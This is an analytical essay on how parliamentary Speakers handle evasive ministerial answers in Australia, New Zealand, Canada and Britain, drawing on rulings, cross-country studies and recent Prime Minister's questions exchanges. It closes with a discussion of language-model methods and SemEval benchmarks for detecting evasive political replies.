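Tony Smith, an Australian Speaker (not Lockwood Smith), ruled that an answer relating to one part of a question is directly relevant. According to the Parliament of South Australia, his predecessors Harry Jenkins and Anna Burke took a similar approach. So the minister can say "my department briefs me every morning", which relates to when the minister found out, and ignore the part about the number of ambulances.

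Under this ruling, a reply to any one part of a question is enough, so each added part lets more replies pass. Asking for more usually has the opposite effect, because a judge who requires a reply to every part will reject some replies that would otherwise have passed. The member probably added the second half to get a more definite answer, but it let the minister choose which half to address.

A long preamble has a similar effect. Suppose the member begins by saying that paramedics are exhausted, that hospital waiting times have doubled and that the government promised to fix both. The Speaker has indicated that a member who does this cannot reasonably end with a short question and insist that the answer keep to it. Waiting times and election promises are now relevant, so the minister can talk about new hospital beds. This is fair to a minister who wants to rebut the accusations, but it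 also helps one who wants to avoid discussing last Friday.

Speakers have been less consistent about attacks on the other side. One told a minister not to engage in "irrelevances" such as contrasting the government with the opposition party. Under another ruling, it is relevant to contrast the government's action with another point of view. So whether a minister can mention the two ambulance stations the previous government closed may depend on the Speaker and on how long the minister talks about them.

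Finally, members may raise only one point of order on relevance during each answer. This limit helps some out-of-order answers escape correction, though it doesn't change which answers are in order. If the minister drifts into the opposition's tax policy after 20 seconds, a member can object and the Speaker can tell the minister to come back to the question. The minister can then say one sentence about ambulances and return to tax. The Speaker may still step in, but members can't raise relevance again during that answer. A member who saves the objection for later avoids this problem, but by then the minister has used most of the three minutes.

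### Substance and adequacy in South Australia

The clearest defence of such rulings comes from South Australia's House of Assembly, where the rule is looser. Under standing order 98, a minister "replies to the substance of the question" and may not debate the matter. On 7 July 2022 the Speaker, Dan Cregan, explained to members why so many of their complaints failed.

Cregan argued that members who raise points of order on relevance are often complaining that the reply is inadequate. In his view, an answer is in order if it goes to the substance of the question "in some way". Whether it answers the question satisfactorily, "or even in any objective sense", is a matter for political discourse. He said question time "allows issues to be raised" and "does not necessarily resolve them".

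He gave several reasons for keeping the Speaker out of it. Questions that look simple can need complicated answers, and the minister has to choose which facts and background to include. The substance of a question is a matter of subjective judgement, and he thought it would remain so unless the House changed the rule. He also mentioned the argument that more rules about answers might just produce more points of order.

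The distinction between substance and adequacy is sound. "About a dozen" is a reply to a "how many" question, even if the member wanted the exact figure and a list of the vehicles. Ruling on adequacy would draw the Speaker into the details, as Michael Cullen feared in New Zealand.

Cregan, however, set the threshold so low that a reply can be in order without containing any answer. He added the phrase "in some way" himself. The standing order says that the minister *replies* to the substance of a question, and a minister can mention the substance at length without replying to it. He also quoted Blackmore's, the chamber's old procedural authority, which says that an answer should be confined to the points of the question, but he said that his chamber no longer followed this practice. His leniency was therefore based more on how earlier Speakers had behaved than on the wording of the rule.

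The "directly relevant" test lets through much the same answers as the test Cregan had to apply, because the federal rulings accept any reply on the policy topic and any reply to one part of the question. Cregan thought "directly relevant" was certainly the stricter test, and its wording is stricter. Victoria's standing orders combine strict wording with leniency. By Cregan's account, the rule there requires answers to be direct, factual and succinct, but also gives the minister discretion to determine their content.

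### The New South Wales reform

The lower house in New South Wales changed its rule for answers from "relevant" to "directly relevant" on 10 May 2022, with support from both main parties and the crossbench. NSW Parliament's *Legislative Assembly adopts new question time* (2022) reports that the House also cut the maximum length of an answer from five minutes to three and said that points of order during answers should not be vexatious or repetitive. The Speaker, Jonathan O'Dea, took the new rule as a clear sign that members wanted fewer answers "straying into unrelated matters".

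O'Dea explained the same day how he would apply the new wording, in a ruling that appears in NSW Parliament's *Considered Rulings and Decisions from the Chair*. Answers now had to go straight to the subject of the question, and some that had been acceptable before would fail. But the wording came from the federal Parliament, and O'Dea also adopted federal rulings that had weakened it over twelve years. These rulings covered preambles and yes-or-no questions, and they distinguished a "directly relevant" answer from a "direct answer", so a minister could give the first without giving the second.

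However, O'Dea also quoted with approval a 2019 ruling by the President of the state's upper house that "a specific question requires a specific answer", while a broad or point-scoring question does not. This is close to Lockwood Smith's approach. But O'Dea said that he would not direct ministers how to answer, or which part of a question to answer. It is hard to see how a Speaker could then insist on a specific answer.

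Greg Piper, who became Speaker in 2023, has described the test as a threshold. In June that year he said that ministers who have reached it have "latitude for the rest of the answer", and he has repeated the point several times since. O'Dea had told ministers not to add material that was not directly relevant, though he would allow a little leeway, particularly in a short preamble. Under Piper's version, the rule still applies to the whole answer, but one good sentence may satisfy it. A minister can say that several ambulances were off the road on Friday for servicing and then spend most of the three minutes on something only loosely connected.

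Nobody seems to have measured whether ministers in New South Wales answer more questions than they did before May 2022. A comparison would be hard to interpret anyway, because a three-minute answer leaves less room to stray than a five-minute one under any test of relevance. Piper gave some indirect evidence in March 2024, when he said that he was following the practice of his own time in the chair and of the preceding four years. That period goes back to 2019, well before the reform. If he meant this literally, the word "directly" made little difference to how much freedom ministers had. But it was a passing remark, and he may not have had the dates in mind.

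### The 2021 inquiry

The federal Procedure Committee returned to question time in *A window on the House* (2021). Its deputy chair, Milton Dick, told the House in *Procedure Committee* (2021) that 3,465 people had responded to its survey and more than 95% of them wanted question time to change. A strong theme in the responses was that ministers failed to answer. People who fill in a survey about parliamentary procedure are not typical voters, so the 95% is weak evidence about the wider public. But the respondents cared about question time, and they were still dissatisfied after a decade of the "directly relevant" requirement.

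The House Standing Committee on Procedure (2021) mainly proposed time limits and changes to how questions are allocated. Members would have 30 seconds to ask a question and ministers two minutes to answer. There would be at least 21 questions a day, and an opposition member could ask one supplementary. The committee also wanted to curb questions in which government members invite a minister to comment on "alternative approaches", which usually means the opposition's. Under these limits, a question and answer would take at most two and a half minutes, which was the average in 1976.

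Another proposal would have banned points of order on relevance during the first 30 seconds of an answer. This would have let ministers give background before coming to the point, and stopped members from objecting before hearing any of the answer. It would also have protected a quarter of the answer time from such objections.

The committee also recommended that the Prime Minister should not be able to pass a question to another minister without first speaking to the matter it raised. Dick, then an opposition MP, cited media reports that the Prime Minister had avoided answering nearly 200 times since taking office. The proposal would have made the Prime Minister say something, but "speaking to the matter" is another test of whether an answer is on topic, and a sentence about the importance of ambulances would presumably meet it.

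The government rejected the two-minute limit and the supplementary questions. The Susan McKinnon Foundation's *Opportunities to improve the operation and effectiveness of the Federal Parliament* (2025) has since proposed both again, with a supplementary for every question. The foundation, a non-partisan group that campaigns for better government, notes an argument against the current three-minute limit, that ministers fill the time instead of responding directly.

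Supplementary questions seem the more promising of the two. A member who can ask "so was it more than ten?" straight after the minister's reply can make an evasion obvious without a ruling from the Speaker. At present, the next question normally goes to a member on the other side of the House, and the subject changes.

The foundation also proposes holding points of order on relevance until the end of question time. It says that they interrupt the session and, citing a former Clerk, that Speakers rarely uphold them. Many may be tactical, but the rulings are so broad that most would fail even if they all identified real evasions. Waiting until the end would make them less useful, since the Speaker could no longer tell the minister to return to the question. The foundation points out that Speakers could still intervene on their own initiative, so much would depend on whether they were willing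 to.

### Speakers from the governing party

Lenient rulings on answers always favour the government, because only ministers give answers. In Australia, the Speaker also usually belongs to the governing party. Rasiah (2010), in *Can the Opposition Effectively Ensure Government Accountability in Question Time*, argues that this makes question time a poor check on ministers. The Australian Speaker stays involved in party affairs and loses the post when the government changes, whereas a Speaker at Westminster gives up party ties.

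Rasiah, who published evidence of ministers' evasions in 2006, studied the transcripts of questions about Iraq from February and March 2003, when the old "relevant" rule was in force. On 6 February Simon Crean, the Labor opposition leader, asked the Prime Minister, John Howard, whether he would tell President Bush in a coming conversation that Australia would not go to war without United Nations authority. Rasiah found only three relevant sentences in Howard's long reply. Most of the rest attacked Labor, partly by comparing Crean with Tony Blair. Members interjected twice, and both times the Speaker rebuked the interjector but not Howard.

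Five days later the foreign minister, Alexander Downer, answered a friendly question about Saddam Hussein's treatment of Iraqi women, then moved on to how the international community should regard Saddam. A Labor member interrupted and received a warning. Downer then strayed further from the question, to Saddam's weapons and the opposition's supposed lack of interest, and the Speaker did not intervene.

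These rebukes are weaker evidence of bias than they look, because interjections are disorderly whatever the minister has been saying, and Rasiah mentions no formal point of order on relevance in either exchange. In his three sentences, Howard also said that the government had not yet decided whether to commit forces. If that was true, his answer was arguably responsive, though it included a long attack, and it would easily have met Piper's threshold.

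The same study found uneven enforcement of a smaller rule, which is more telling because the rule applies to both sides. Members must address their remarks to the Speaker, so they should not call each other "you". On 5 February the Speaker corrected Crean for doing so, then let Howard do it twice in his reply. Rasiah found no case of the Speaker correcting a minister for this. Rasiah still allows the Speaker some excuse, since Crean had time to prepare his words and Howard did not.

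The study is a qualitative reading of selected exchanges on one topic over two months. It shows that a Speaker let ministers change the subject while rebuking those who objected. It can't establish how often this happened or whether party loyalty was the reason.

Rasiah also thinks the opposition was partly to blame. One of Crean's questions opened with jibes at the Treasurer and then asked five separate questions about Australian forces in the Gulf, more than any minister could be expected to remember. Under the later ruling that an answer need only be relevant to one part of a question, the minister could have been directly relevant by addressing any of the five. Crean's question illustrates the 1993 committee's point that the attitudes of questioners matter too.

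A partisan chamber can protect lenient rulings even if the Speaker is impartial. Members can ask the House to overturn a ruling, but the government usually has the votes, so it can reverse rulings it finds too strict, while the opposition can rarely reverse those it finds too lenient. In Queensland in March 2026, Michael Berkman (2026), a Greens member, moved dissent from a ruling that had spared the Premier from answering his question. Labor and one independent supported the motion, and the governing LNP and the Katter party voted against it.

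But party loyalty can't fully explain leniency. Cregan and Piper both sat as independents, and their rulings were as generous to ministers as any in Canberra. They still needed their colleagues' votes to become Speaker, so they may have been under some pressure. They also gave reasons that an impartial person could accept, such as precedent and the difficulty of judging what a complicated question requires.

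The Susan McKinnon Foundation wants presiding officers to stay away from their parties' meetings, except extraordinary ones such as leadership ballots, as most recent Speakers have done. It would also require the Speaker and Deputy Speaker to come from opposite sides if one of them belongs to the government. These changes might well have helped Crean with "you". They would do less about evasive answers, because even a fair Speaker would inherit the same rulings on policy topics and partial replies, and would have to apply them or persuade the House to accept something stricter.

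## Written rules and answered questions in four parliaments

Speakers' rulings show which evasive answers ministers are allowed to give, but not how often they give them. For *Accountability or Inability* (2008), Andrew McGowan, an official of Australia's House of Representatives, read the transcripts of question time in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain for 11 May, 20 June and 18 October 2006 (19 October in New Zealand, which had no question time on the 18th). He marked each of 561 questions as answered, partially answered or not answered.

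Australian ministers left 55% of non-government questions unanswered, compared with 24% in Canada, 23% in New Zealand and 8.8% in Britain. On 11 May, they fully answered none of the ten non-government questions.

Yet Australia's standing orders required answers to be relevant, while Britain and Canada had no standing order on answers at all. Britain did have a convention, set out in *Erskine May*, the standard guide to Commons procedure, that ministers should keep to the points in the question, with some latitude. New Zealand had the most detailed rules of the four and did no better than Canada. Margaret Wilson was New Zealand's Speaker in 2006, so the 23% comes from a period when a reply only had to be relevant to the subject.

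A written relevance rule didn't guarantee answers. The comparison doesn't show that such rules make answers worse, though, because the four chambers differ in many other ways. McGowan blamed the Speakers: he thought "relevant" would have been enough if they had enforced it, and he saw no reason to expect them to enforce a stricter rule any better. The House still adopted a stricter rule in 2010, requiring answers to be "directly relevant".

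### Friendly questions and the overall rate

Australia looks much better if all its questions are counted together. Ministers at least partly answered 73% of them, compared with 77% in Canada, 80% in New Zealand and 96% in Britain.

Australia's overall figure is so high because half of the questions came from the government's own backbenchers, and McGowan counted all 29 of those as answered. The government arranges these questions, known as "Dorothy Dixers", in advance, and ministers bring scripted replies. In Canada, only nine of the 122 questions came from the government side. If Australian ministers had faced Canada's mix of friendly and unfriendly questions, and had answered each kind at the rate they actually did, their overall rate would have been about 49%.

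McGowan included friendly questions because he wanted to know how much ministers tell parliament, and a scripted reply can contain useful information. But a minister's reply to a friendly question is poor evidence of how that minister treats an awkward one. Any pass rate that combines easy and hard cases has this problem, and the more easy cases there are, the better a lenient judge will look.

The choice of measure also affects which parliament ranks first. McGowan's main measure was the number of questions per day that were at least partly answered. New Zealand ranked first with 58, ahead of Britain with 52, Canada with 31 and Australia with 14. Its ministers left about 14 questions a day unanswered, but it still ranked first because its members asked 73.

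Britain's lead on non-government questions also narrows if only full answers are counted. Its ministers fully answered 46% of them, compared with 43% in Canada and 42% in New Zealand. Most of the lead comes from partial answers, which made up 45% of the British total and about a third in the other two parliaments. British ministers seem to have partly answered some questions that a Canadian minister might not have answered at all.

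### One main reader and three days

The comparison therefore depends heavily on where McGowan drew the line between a partial answer and no answer. He acknowledged that the coding was subjective and asked five other people to assess two randomly chosen questions from each chamber. All five agreed with him on one of the eight questions, four agreed on three, three agreed on another three, and only two agreed on the last, which was British. Agreement averaged 70%.

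That level of agreement is not very good, but most of the disagreements were about whether an answer was full or partial. McGowan marked only one of the eight replies as not answered. Four of the five readers agreed, and none of the five gave that mark to any other reply. The readers were more generous than McGowan in nine of the twelve disagreements. So they broadly supported his distinction between some answer and none, although one unanswered question is too few to test it properly.

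Three days is also a small sample, especially for Australia, which had only 29 non-government questions. If those were a random sample from a longer period, the true share of unanswered questions could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 72%. Even the low end is well above the other chambers' figures. But the questions were not independent, because an opposition often spends a whole session on one or two subjects, and a minister with something to hide that day will evade repeatedly. McGowan also knew which parliament each reply came from. Researchers have since scored Canadian answers automatically, which makes much larger samples possible.

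Australia's last place is probably right, then, while the order of Canada and New Zealand means nothing.

### What else differed between the chambers

McGowan describes several other differences that might explain the results.

| | Australia | Canada | New Zealand | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing order on answers | "Relevant" | None | Detailed | None |
| Advance notice | No | No | First questions | First questions |
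| Follow-up questions | Almost never | Standard | Standard | Standard |
| Ministers attend by rota | No | No | No | Yes |
| Speaker | Partisan | Partisan | Partisan | Non-partisan |
| Non-government questions in sample | 29 | 113 | 182 | 80 |
| Fully answered | 17% | 43% | 42% | 46% |
| Partly answered | 28% | 33% | 35% | 45% |
| Not answered | 55% | 24% | 23% | 8.8% |

Canadian ministers had no advance notice of questions and did about as well as New Zealand's, though notice ought to make it harder for ministers to plead ignorance, as it did under Lockwood Smith. In New Zealand, notice covered only the primary questions, which made up 12 of the 73 asked on an average day. The rest were follow-ups. British members had to submit their first questions three days ahead.

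Britain's lead could be explained by its rota, under which each department faced questions only once or twice a month, so members could examine its work more systematically. McGowan had little doubt that this improved accountability, but he didn't want a rota for Australia because he thought it would remove too much of the political confrontation from question time. A rota can't explain why Canada and New Zealand, which had none, did so much better than Australia.

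McGowan's preferred remedy was to limit questions to 30 seconds and answers to one minute, which would allow about 40 questions an hour. Australian replies were by far the longest in the four parliaments and the least likely to count as answers, so the extra length didn't bring more information. But the long replies were mostly to government members, averaging 2 minutes 48 seconds, compared with 1 minute 19 seconds for replies to the opposition. A one-minute limit would cut replies to the opposition by only 19 seconds on average, so its main benefit would be more questions.

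He also gave some of the credit for Britain's record to its non-partisan Speaker, arguing that the Speaker's independence makes it possible to keep ministers to the point. Australia's Speaker had suspended 110 opposition members for bad behaviour in the current parliament and only four from the government. McGowan accepted that opposition members behaved worse, but found the gap alarming. But the Speakers of Canada and New Zealand were partisan too, and Britain's has long denied having authority over answers. Any difference Britain's Speaker made may have come from controlling the session's pace, by calling for brevity and deciding how many follow-ups a minister must face before the House moves on.

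Australia was also the only one of the four parliaments to do without follow-up questions. Its standing orders allowed them, but nearly every Speaker chose not to. The exception was Speaker Halverson, who permitted immediate follow-ups in 1996 before later Speakers dropped them. Comparing answers from that period with answers from just after it would be a better test than comparing four countries, because the relevance rule was the same throughout. For now, the only evidence for follow-ups is that the one chamber without them did badly.

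### Why a follow-up may do more than a ruling

Follow-ups are also likely to work better than relevance rulings because most evasions are relevant. A few years after McGowan's study, Canada's New Democratic Party unsuccessfully proposed a rule on the relevance of answers. On the day of the vote, *Yesterday in parliamentary irrelevancy*, in the magazine *Maclean's*, applied the idea to the previous day's replies. The writer thought a Speaker might have cut off only one of them, in which the trade minister ignored a question about the economy of southwestern Ontario and talked about a deal with Europe. Other ministers had not necessarily answered, for instance when asked what the government had spent on flying European officials around, but nearly all of them had stayed on the subject.

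The proposal's opponents included the Conservative MP Scott Reid, who argued that its wording and mechanics would make it unworkable. Another Conservative, Michelle Rempel, wanted members and ministers to police themselves. The article suggests a simpler objection, that very few answers would have broken the rule.

When follow-ups are allowed, the questioner decides whether the reply was good enough. The questioner knows what the question was meant to find out, so they can ask narrower ones until almost the only adequate replies are yes, no or a refusal. A minister who wants to avoid answering then has to do so again, in front of an audience that has just heard the question repeated.

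In the earlier model, the payoff under the lenient judge was 1 higher for evading than for answering. If the embarrassment of repeatedly dodging the same question outweighs that difference, answering becomes the minister's better choice, even though the judge is no stricter.

On 18 March 2026, Kemi Badenoch, the Leader of the Opposition, asked the Prime Minister, Sir Keir Starmer, whether he had personally spoken to Peter Mandelson about Mandelson's relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein before making him ambassador to Washington. According to the transcript on Westminster Brief, a site that republishes Hansard, Starmer said that the appointment was a mistake, that he had apologised and that he had since strengthened the appointment process. He didn't say whether he had spoken to Mandelson, but his answer would have passed a relevance test like Australia's because all of it was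 on the subject.

Badenoch asked again and demanded a yes or no. Starmer said that Mandelson "was asked questions and gave untruthful replies", without saying who had asked them. She tried once more, and he referred to the process again before talking about a member of her team. She then told the House that "we can only assume that he did not speak to Peter Mandelson". Starmer did not correct her in any of his three remaining replies.

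The follow-ups failed to get an answer, but anyone listening could tell that Starmer hadn't given one and draw a conclusion from that. Each follow-up also used up one of Badenoch's six questions and gave Starmer another chance to attack the opposition. The tactic worked only because she kept to one short factual question. When a member uses follow-ups to make new accusations, the minister can choose what to reply to. McGowan lists such accusations as a common objection to follow-ups.

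### Judging answers and politicising the Chair

That exchange was part of a longer dispute. In *Speaker urged to stop Keir Starmer avoiding MPs' questions*, the BBC presenter Matt Chorley reported on 61 letters and emails that the Speaker, Sir Lindsay Hoyle, received in January 2026 about Prime Minister's questions. The overwhelming majority complained that Starmer did not answer and that Hoyle did nothing about it, and one correspondent suggested that Hoyle resign.

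The House of Commons had the best record in McGowan's study, but only one of his three dates there was a Wednesday, the day of Prime Minister's questions. His British figures therefore mostly describe departmental ministers, and we can learn little from them about the weekly contest between party leaders. In 2001 the Speaker thought it right to allow those leaders more latitude than other members.

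Members pressed Hoyle on 18 March and again a week later, when Sir Edward Leigh complained that Starmer answered every question by referring to the opposition's policies. Hoyle said it was "not for me to judge whether the answer is correct", because that would be "politicising the Chair". According to the transcript on Westminster Brief, he added that the House could give him that power, but he did not have it now. His office told Chorley that deciding whether an answer was satisfactory "would require a political assessment". *Erskine May* supports him on the present rules, since it makes ministers responsible for their answers.

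The argument has some force. Strict rulings on answers could only go against the government, and a non-partisan Speaker would struggle to look neutral if that happened every week. Lockwood Smith, who made ministers answer in New Zealand, was less open to the charge of bias because he was correcting members of his own party.

Judging some answers would also draw the Speaker into the political argument. On 25 March, Badenoch asked whether Starmer would approve licences for two North Sea gasfields. He said the decision belonged by law to the Energy Secretary. She accused him of hiding behind legal process and said a prime minister could change the law. The leader of the Liberal Democrats, a former energy secretary who had granted such licences himself, then said Starmer was right. Hoyle could not have decided whether Starmer's answer was good without interpreting the legislation and taking a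 side.

But Hoyle's words are about whether an answer is correct, and most of the complaints were that no answer was given. A Speaker could have accepted the reply on the gasfields as a plain statement that Starmer could not do what Badenoch asked, and left others to argue about the law. The Mandelson question required no legal knowledge, and it clearly went unanswered. Ruling on some questions would therefore risk politicising the Chair much more than ruling on others.

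The Speaker does sometimes intervene in answers. Hansard records that the 2001 statement ruled out ministers "discussing Opposition policies at length" and putting a series of questions to opposition spokesmen. Hoyle enforced something like this on 15 April. Badenoch had asked what was holding up the government's defence investment plan, and Starmer had moved on to her statements about the war in Iran. Hansard (2026) records that Hoyle stopped him mid-sentence with "Prime Minister, it is Prime Minister's questions" and called Badenoch. This ended the digression but didn't require Starmer to go back to the delay.

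The next day Jesse Norman, who speaks for the Conservatives on Commons business, said that Starmer had ignored the question in 23 of his last 24 replies to Badenoch. Sir Alan Campbell, the Leader of the House, replied that it was not unusual for ministers "not to give the answer that the Opposition want" (Hansard, 2026).

Norman's count is too harsh, because it includes the exchange on the gasfields, where Starmer's first few replies directly addressed who could approve the licences. On 15 April he also gave a reason of sorts for the delay, saying that this was the first line-by-line review of defence budgets in 18 years. McGowan would probably have marked several of these replies as partial answers. Chris Ward, a government minister, told Chorley that Starmer always began with a factual answer before attacking. Ward's claim is too generous, as the Mandelson exchange shows. When Chorley asked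 Downing Street about the complaints, a spokesperson said that Starmer had made the right decisions on the war and Badenoch the wrong ones.

People who wanted someone to intervene had few options. Officials rejected a petition on the UK Parliament website, *The Prime Minister should give proper answers at Prime Minister's Questions*, explaining that the Speaker was responsible for order and the Prime Minister for answers, not Parliament as a whole. There were no plans to change the rules when Chorley wrote. Starmer took questions for the last time in July (ABC News, *Starmer says his political journey is over at his last question session*, 2026), so any change would now apply to his successors.

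### Complaints about written answers

Members who get a late or unsatisfactory written answer can complain to the Commons Procedure Committee, a cross-party group of MPs. The committee trialled this system, and UK Parliament's *Report published on Written Parliamentary Questions* (2013) announced that the committee wanted to take on the role permanently. Following up complaints had led departments to give better answers in a number of cases. The committee also held two hearings about the Department for Education, whose answers were often late.

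The announcement gives no success rate for complaints. But the committee has advantages over a Speaker. It can take its time, compare the answer with the question and ask the department to try again, and it doesn't have to accuse a minister of evasion in front of the whole House.

Even so, it has found lateness easier to monitor than quality. Departments are supposed to answer 85% of written questions on time, which for an ordinary question means within five working days, according to the Procedure Committee. There is no equivalent target for answers that contain the information requested, so a department can meet its target with prompt replies that leave the information out. In May 2024 the committee asked for quality to count as much as punctuality. Its chair, Dame Karen Bradley, said in remarks published by WiredGov that timeliness had improved overall but that some responses were "simply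 not up to scratch".

The number of questions has also grown, to over 600 per sitting day by late 2025, more than double the long-term average, according to the Hansard Society's *Written Parliamentary Questions* (2026). In an answer that appears in Parallel Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026), the government said that this volume "inevitably has an impact on the quality of the answers". Campbell told the Procedure Committee in June (*Oral evidence*, 2026) that each answer costs about £230, based on the 2012 estimate of £164 adjusted for inflation, and he suspected that the true figure was higher. He also admitted that some departments needed to give answering a higher priority.

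Poor answers may be adding to the volume of written questions. Ben Obese-Jecty, a Conservative who reportedly asks more written questions than any other MP, said that when a department simply refers him to an earlier answer, that answer may refer to a still earlier one. He can go back three or four questions before finding that the department never answered. He named the Foreign Office as probably the worst offender. He also sends many follow-up questions when an answer does contain something, and said that pursuing it often produces quite a lot more information.

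Another Conservative, Charlie Dewhirst, told the same inquiry (Procedure Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026) that departments sometimes refuse information in a written answer and then release it in full under a freedom of information request. Both men belong to the opposition, and one of them helps to create the volume of questions that ministers complain about. But if Dewhirst is right, the departments had the information when they refused it. They may release it later because freedom of information law gives the requester a right to it and a regulator to appeal to.

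The inquiry that heard this evidence opened in November 2025. The Procedure Committee reported on 15 September 2026 and proposed overhauling the written question system to deal with the rising number of questions and the quality of the answers. The government and the House administration published their responses on 23 November. The committee has yet to report on a separate inquiry into how individual departments performed between 2024 and 2026.

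## Language models that detect evasive political answers

A language model can score tens of thousands of ministers' answers, far more than McGowan could read for his comparison of parliaments. That would make it a useful substitute for a Speaker, provided it can distinguish an answer to the question from a remark on the same subject.

### Picking the real answer out of a pile

Alvarez and Morrier (2025), in *Measuring the Quality of Answers in Political Q&As with Large Language Models*, studied Question Period, the 45 minutes a day in which members of the Canadian House of Commons question ministers. They reason that a good answer fits its own question and few others. If a minister engages with what the member asked, a reader given the question should be able to pick out the reply from a random set. A reply about how hard the government is working would be difficult to pick out because it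 could belong to thousands of questions.

They collected 58,343 exchanges from 2006 to 2021 and started with a small language model that other researchers had trained on 215 million questions and answers from online forums. The model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with related meanings get similar embeddings. The similarity between a question and an answer is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated.

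Alvarez and Morrier then trained the model further on 5% of the exchanges. They used batches of eight, according to Morrier (2025), in *Essays on Political Accountability and Representation*, the thesis that contains the supplementary results. For each question in a batch, the model compares all eight answers and gives the real one the probability

P(real answer) = exp(α × similarity of the real answer) / sum of exp(α × similarity) over all eight answers,

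where α is a fixed number that controls how much small differences in similarity matter. Training adjusts the model to raise this probability, so nobody has to label any answer as good or bad. Afterwards, an answer's score is simply its similarity to its question.

The 54,914 exchanges kept for analysis scored 0.54 on average, well above randomly matched questions and answers. For 56% of questions, the model ranked the real answer among the top 100 in the whole collection.

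On this measure, ministers gave by far the most relevant answers to their own backbenchers. Smaller opposition parties generally got more relevant answers than the official opposition, and parties closer to the government's politics did better than more distant ones. The New Democratic Party did especially well in the parliament that ended in 2021, when the Liberal government relied on its votes. Alvarez and Morrier had expected minority governments to give more relevant answers in general, but the Conservatives gave less relevant answers when they were in a minority.

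### Answering or staying on the subject

To check the measure, they labelled 500 exchanges by hand. Full replies averaged 0.63, intermediate replies 0.55 and non-replies 0.43, so the score gives some indication of whether a minister answered. But full replies and non-replies differ by only about one standard deviation. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with that standard deviation, a randomly chosen full reply will outscore a randomly chosen non-reply only about 77% of the time.

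The training method probably explains much of the overlap. The seven wrong answers in a batch can come from anywhere in 15 years of debate, so most are about other subjects, such as pensions or fisheries. If the question is how many ambulances were out of service, a reply that praises ambulance crews stands out without giving a number. Suppose α is 20, this reply has a similarity of 0.6 to the question, and each of the others has 0.3. The model then gives the evasive reply a probability of 98%, so training on this example barely changes the model. If the other seven replies were also about ambulances and had a similarity of 0.55, the probability would be 28%, and the model would have to use more than the subject to raise it. Drawing the wrong answers from debates on the same subject would therefore be a harder and more useful test.

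The highest-scoring exchanges suggest that repeating a question's wording helps an answer score well. In the top exchange, which scored 0.95, a government member mentioned that injured veterans might receive $4,000 to $6,000 a month and asked for an update on their benefits. The reply repeated those figures and added that some veterans received over $10,000. In the next, a member asked what the government was doing about the "wasteful and ineffective" long-gun registry. The minister described it in the same words and said that ending it was "exactly what we are doing".

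A real answer to a hostile question can also score well. A member asked a minister, a former Toronto police chief, for the source of a disputed figure on guns. The minister named the source, and the answer scored 0.94.

In one low-scoring exchange, a member accused the finance minister of paying a friend $200,000 for a 20-page speech and demanded a resignation. The reply was that two people had done several months of work on policy and communications. Alvarez and Morrier describe this reply as generic talking points, but it directly disputes the accusation. It scored −0.15, lower than the answer from a minister who responded to a question about China by congratulating four newly elected members.

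Alvarez and Morrier acknowledge that a reply can score well by rephrasing the question, and they treat relevance as necessary but not sufficient for a good answer. They doubt that the model could learn to recognise evasions, though, because they expect a successful evasion to move off the subject. The parliamentary record suggests that an evasion can stay on the subject, as Sir Keir Starmer's first reply about Peter Mandelson did.

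They also conclude that Question Period effectively allows members to obtain insightful answers, but according to Morrier, their own hand labels classed 189 of the 500 replies as non-replies and only 117 as full replies. The measure is better suited to comparing large groups of answers than to judging a single one. The groups also need to face similar questions, because a scripted reply to a friendly question will naturally share more of the question's wording.

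### Nine ways to reply

SemEval is a series of competitions in which research teams build systems for the same language task. *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) describes one about evasive answers, for which 124 teams registered. The teams received about 3,450 questions and answers from 287 interviews with four US presidents between 2006 and 2023. The organisers had used ChatGPT to split multi-part questions. Three trained annotators, supervised by someone with a background in political science, then checked the splits and labelled the replies.

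Each reply has one of three clarity labels and one of nine finer labels. Possible replies to the question "How many ambulances were out of service last Friday night?" illustrate them:

| Clarity label | Finer label | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | "Eleven." |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | "Thirty of our 41 were on the road." |
| Ambivalent | General | "A small part of the fleet." |
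| Ambivalent | Partial | "In the city, six." |
| Ambivalent | Dodging | "Let me tell you about our new hospital." |
| Ambivalent | Deflection | "Some were, because the last government cut the repair budget." |
| Clear non-reply | Declining to answer | "I won't discuss operational figures." |
| Clear non-reply | Claims ignorance | "I don't know." |
| Clear non-reply | Clarification | "Which region do you mean?" |

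The clarity labels don't match the distinction between responsive and evasive replies. "Thirty of our 41" is labelled ambivalent, even though listeners can work out the answer by subtraction. An honest "I don't know" misleads nobody but is labelled a "clear non-reply". A judge that accepted only answers labelled "clear reply" would reject both, along with the remark about the new hospital.

The organisers had all three annotators label the same 317 exchanges and measured their agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.97 for distinguishing clear replies from non-replies, 0.71 for clear from ambivalent replies, and 0.65 for ambivalent replies from non-replies. Agreement was lower still on some finer distinctions, such as general versus implicit answers (0.43). So the annotators rarely confused an answer with a refusal,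 but they often disagreed about the replies in between, where the evasions are.

The competition scored systems by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for all the labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. A label's F1 score combines how often a system is right when it uses the label with the share of true cases it finds. The best system scored 0.89 on the three clarity labels, and the next two scored 0.85. On the nine finer labels, the best score was 0.68, no better than the organisers' baseline, and the median was about 0.52.

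That gap makes the systems look worse at detecting evasion than they are. TeleAI won both contests by predicting the finer label first and then looking up the clarity label it belongs to. If its system calls a deflection a dodge, the finer label is wrong but the clarity label is still right. That mistake doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the president answered, but calling a deflection an explicit answer does.

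### Replies that sound like answers

Syed and Pedersen (2026) published examples of such mistakes in *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6*. They trained a small language model on the labelled replies and additional synthetic ones, and it scored 0.76 on the clarity labels.

In February 2016 a journalist asked whether the president would consider a recess appointment if the Senate refused to give the nominee a hearing. Such an appointment fills a post while the Senate is away and so avoids its vote. The president said there was "more than enough time to go through regular order", meaning the normal process, and predicted hearings and a vote. The system labelled this a clear reply, although the president had left open what would happen if the Senate refused.

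In June 2006 a journalist asked whether the president had "a specific target" for reducing violence. The president said, "Enough for the Government to succeed," and the system again classified the reply as clear. Syed and Pedersen think the assertive wording caused both errors. People can also miss an evasive answer when it is fluent.

The system made the opposite mistake with some blunt replies. In January 1953 a journalist asked the president about having called something a "billion dollar steal". He answered, "You left off two zeros. It's a hundred billion dollars." The system labelled this reply ambivalent. It gave the same label to a reply from 1980, when a journalist asked whether an apology would "rule out the question of honor" and was told, "Yes. The United States is not going to apologize."

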